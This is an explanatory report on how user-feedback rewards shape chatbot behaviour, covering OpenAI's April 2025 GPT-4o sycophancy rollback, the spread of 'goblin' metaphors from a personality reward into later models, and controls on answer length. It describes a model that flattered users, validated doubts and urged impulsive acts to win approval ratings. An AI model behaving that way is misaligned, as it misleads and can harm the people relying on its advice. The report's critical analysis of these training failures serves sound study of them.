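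### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

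The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has not published the weight of this signal. In the company's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 30%, the candid answer leads by 0.10. Suppose also that each of three changes moves 5 percentage points of weight from the main signal to the thumbs signal. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.05, but all three together put the flattering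 answer ahead by 0.05. A team that tested the changes one at a time would not have seen the reversal. The real changes may have weakened the main signal in other ways, which OpenAI did not describe.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such a test can't easily reveal this kind of fault, because it relies on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are much the same evidence as the reward. A policy trained towards thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them, whether it gives better advice or more compliments. Bai and colleagues' check with two reward models had the same weakness.

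Users can also rate a response before they know whether it helped them. Someone who asks whether to leave a secure job, and reads that the plan is brave and inspired, may press thumbs-up within seconds but not know for a year whether the advice was good. OpenAI said in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

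Other checks before the release could have caught the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Its written rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable user tests over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

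In the two days after the rollout, OpenAI recognised the fault from early use and internal signals, including user feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to include tests for sycophancy in its release decisions, to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user tests look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

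OpenAI said that user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. But its published accounts do not isolate the effect of the ratings, which would require training the same update with and without them, as Meta did with hearts. OpenAI also gave no figures for how often the model flattered people. Nor did it report how long the answers were, so the case is evidence about sycophancy and not about verbosity.

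### A reward for playfulness and the spread of goblins

Training on users' heart and thumbs ratings rewards whatever pleases them. A developer can also reward a particular style, as OpenAI did for a feature that lets people choose ChatGPT's personality. One option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor who undercuts pretension. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the reward for this personality led its models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

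In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming at the time.

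The increase in mentions of goblins was bigger with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of its answers but 66.7% of the mentions. An average Nerdy answer therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average answer without that personality. The personality's instructions to be playful partly explained this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

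The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher. OpenAI did not report the weight of this reward, the number of datasets or how much higher the scores typically were. The answers with these words were probably also more playful in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the words themselves caused the higher scores. A better-controlled test would replace "goblin" with a plain word in an otherwise identical answer and score both versions, much as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did with bold text and lists.

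OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions. To see whether the habit was spreading, the researchers tracked mentions of the creatures during training in answers with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 2 to 6 in 100 answers with the instructions, they might also triple from 2 to 6 in 10,000 answers without them. A change in the model's general tendencies would explain this pattern, since the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. Other changes during training could have raised both rates, but the Nerdy reward is the most likely cause, because OpenAI found that it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures.

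The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reused answers written by its models as training data. The loop works like this:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of them mention goblins.
2. Training makes such answers more common.
3. The developer collects the model's answers and uses some of them as examples for supervised fine-tuning, or as preference data.
4. A model that imitates these examples mentions goblins more readily, so later training has more of them to reward and collect.

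Suppose the reward doubles the share of answers that mention goblins in each round of training, and each new model starts from the share the last one reached. An initial 1% would become 8% after three rounds. If the developer then removes the reward, the next model may still start at 8%, because it learns from earlier models' answers.

GPT-5.5 fits this account. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from rewards during GPT-5.5's own training.

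OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

The goblin case suggests how a habit of elaboration could outlast the reward that caused it. If a reward for one personality favoured long answers, people who had chosen another personality might also get longer answers, and the next model might learn from those answers. The habit would be harder to remove than mentions of goblins, because a program can't find unnecessary paragraphs by searching for a word.

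### What developers say they want

Developers' stated aims already discourage much of this behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives reasons for both long and short answers. The model should be thorough, do tedious tasks without complaint, and produce something the user can use immediately, such as a complete email. It should also leave out uninformative or redundant text, which wastes the reader's time and the money of developers who pay by the token. It shouldn't repeat the user's request or what it has already told them, or add excessive caveats and apologies.

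In OpenAI's examples, a voice assistant that is asked how similar people are to chimpanzees should answer without asking what the user likes best about chimpanzees. If someone asks what to consider for a 30th birthday party, it should name a few things and ask whether they want more, because a full list would overload a listener. But a person who asks for the causes of the First World War in detail should get several paragraphs. OpenAI treats these rules as defaults that a user's instructions or the context can override.

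OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it had changed how it uses feedback since the GPT-4o update. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

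The qualification "non-beneficial" leaves a lot to judgment. OpenAI does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and regards return visits as a sign of usefulness. They are better evidence than time spent, since a muddled answer may discourage the user from coming back. But people also return to things that flatter them. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with return visits, and the resulting chatbot was warmer but scored lower on helpfulness.

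Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, so that people come back because they benefit and not because they feel compelled to.

These documents describe intended behaviour, but they are not rewards, and training may not produce that behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec and that training can accidentally teach them to go against it. An update to GPT-4o had this effect in April 2025. A written rule still gives researchers something to test for, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy until after that update.

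### Settings, instructions and the cost of extra text

Developers also let customers control length directly. OpenAI's help pages list token limits, verbosity settings, clear instructions, examples and stop sequences (text that ends the answer when the model writes it). A token limit alone can cut an answer off mid-sentence, while a verbosity setting or an instruction is meant to make the model plan a shorter one. The Model Spec therefore calls for telling the model about any unusual limit, so that it can divide a long job into parts instead of breaking off. Users can also ask for a different tone, depth or format in ordinary words.

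Many customers pay for each token, so they have a financial reason to use these controls. IT Brew's *How keeping LLM responses short can boost your AI plans* describes a plugin called Caveman that cuts a coding assistant's replies to the essentials, as in "Authenticate API." Its creator, Julius Brussee, wrote it after noticing how many of his tokens were pleasantries, hedging and transitions. Users of such tools include developers at OpenAI, Nvidia and GitHub. Mridul Nagpal, whose company Krazimo builds AI systems for other firms, sets limits such as 2,000 tokens for one step of an automated process.

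The interviews are useful evidence because customers pay for the text and have to work with it, while raters who prefer a longer answer do neither. However, much of the text in an automated process has no human reader, so a friendly sentence that someone might enjoy in conversation only adds cost there. The interviews are also too few to show how many customers suppress extra text or how much useful detail they lose.

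Not all users want shorter responses. Brady Lewis of the marketing consultancy Marketri restricts output for routine reports but wants extra information and suggestions when he is building a website. He advised IT Brew's readers against cutting everything.

### The limits of evidence from public use

Companies have far more users than any laboratory study, and they need that many to measure rare reactions. If people leave one heart per thousand answers and each completed only the minimum of eight exchanges, the 201 people who wrote documents with CollabLLM and its rivals might have left about two hearts in total. Even with a million prompts for each version, Meta's evidence for the smaller increase was fairly weak (p = 0.034). Outside researchers can't easily repeat a test on this scale, and they can't see the rewards and training data behind a commercial chatbot.

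Meta's test is the most informative of the three cases because the researchers trained versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then assigned users to them at random. This is good evidence that the reward caused both the extra hearts and the change in tone. OpenAI had good evidence that something was wrong in its two cases, but less evidence of how much each change contributed, because it worked out the causes afterwards from models in which many things had changed at once.

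All three accounts come from the companies that built the chatbots. The faults they describe are believable, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing one, and only the company could have traced the goblins to a reward. But companies also choose which incidents to publish and which numbers to leave out, so we can't tell from three published cases how often rewards go wrong or how many style rewards have worked as intended.

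This evidence doesn't show whether people were better off. Users usually give hearts and thumbs before they have acted on an answer, and they may return out of habit rather than because the chatbot is useful. A company could randomly assign users to versions trained with different rewards for several months, then ask a sample of them, a week after a conversation, whether the advice had worked and whether they had needed all of it. The results would depend on memory and on who chose to reply, but they would come from people who had had time to act on the advice. Meta and OpenAI already test different versions on their users, so they could add such questions without building a new system.
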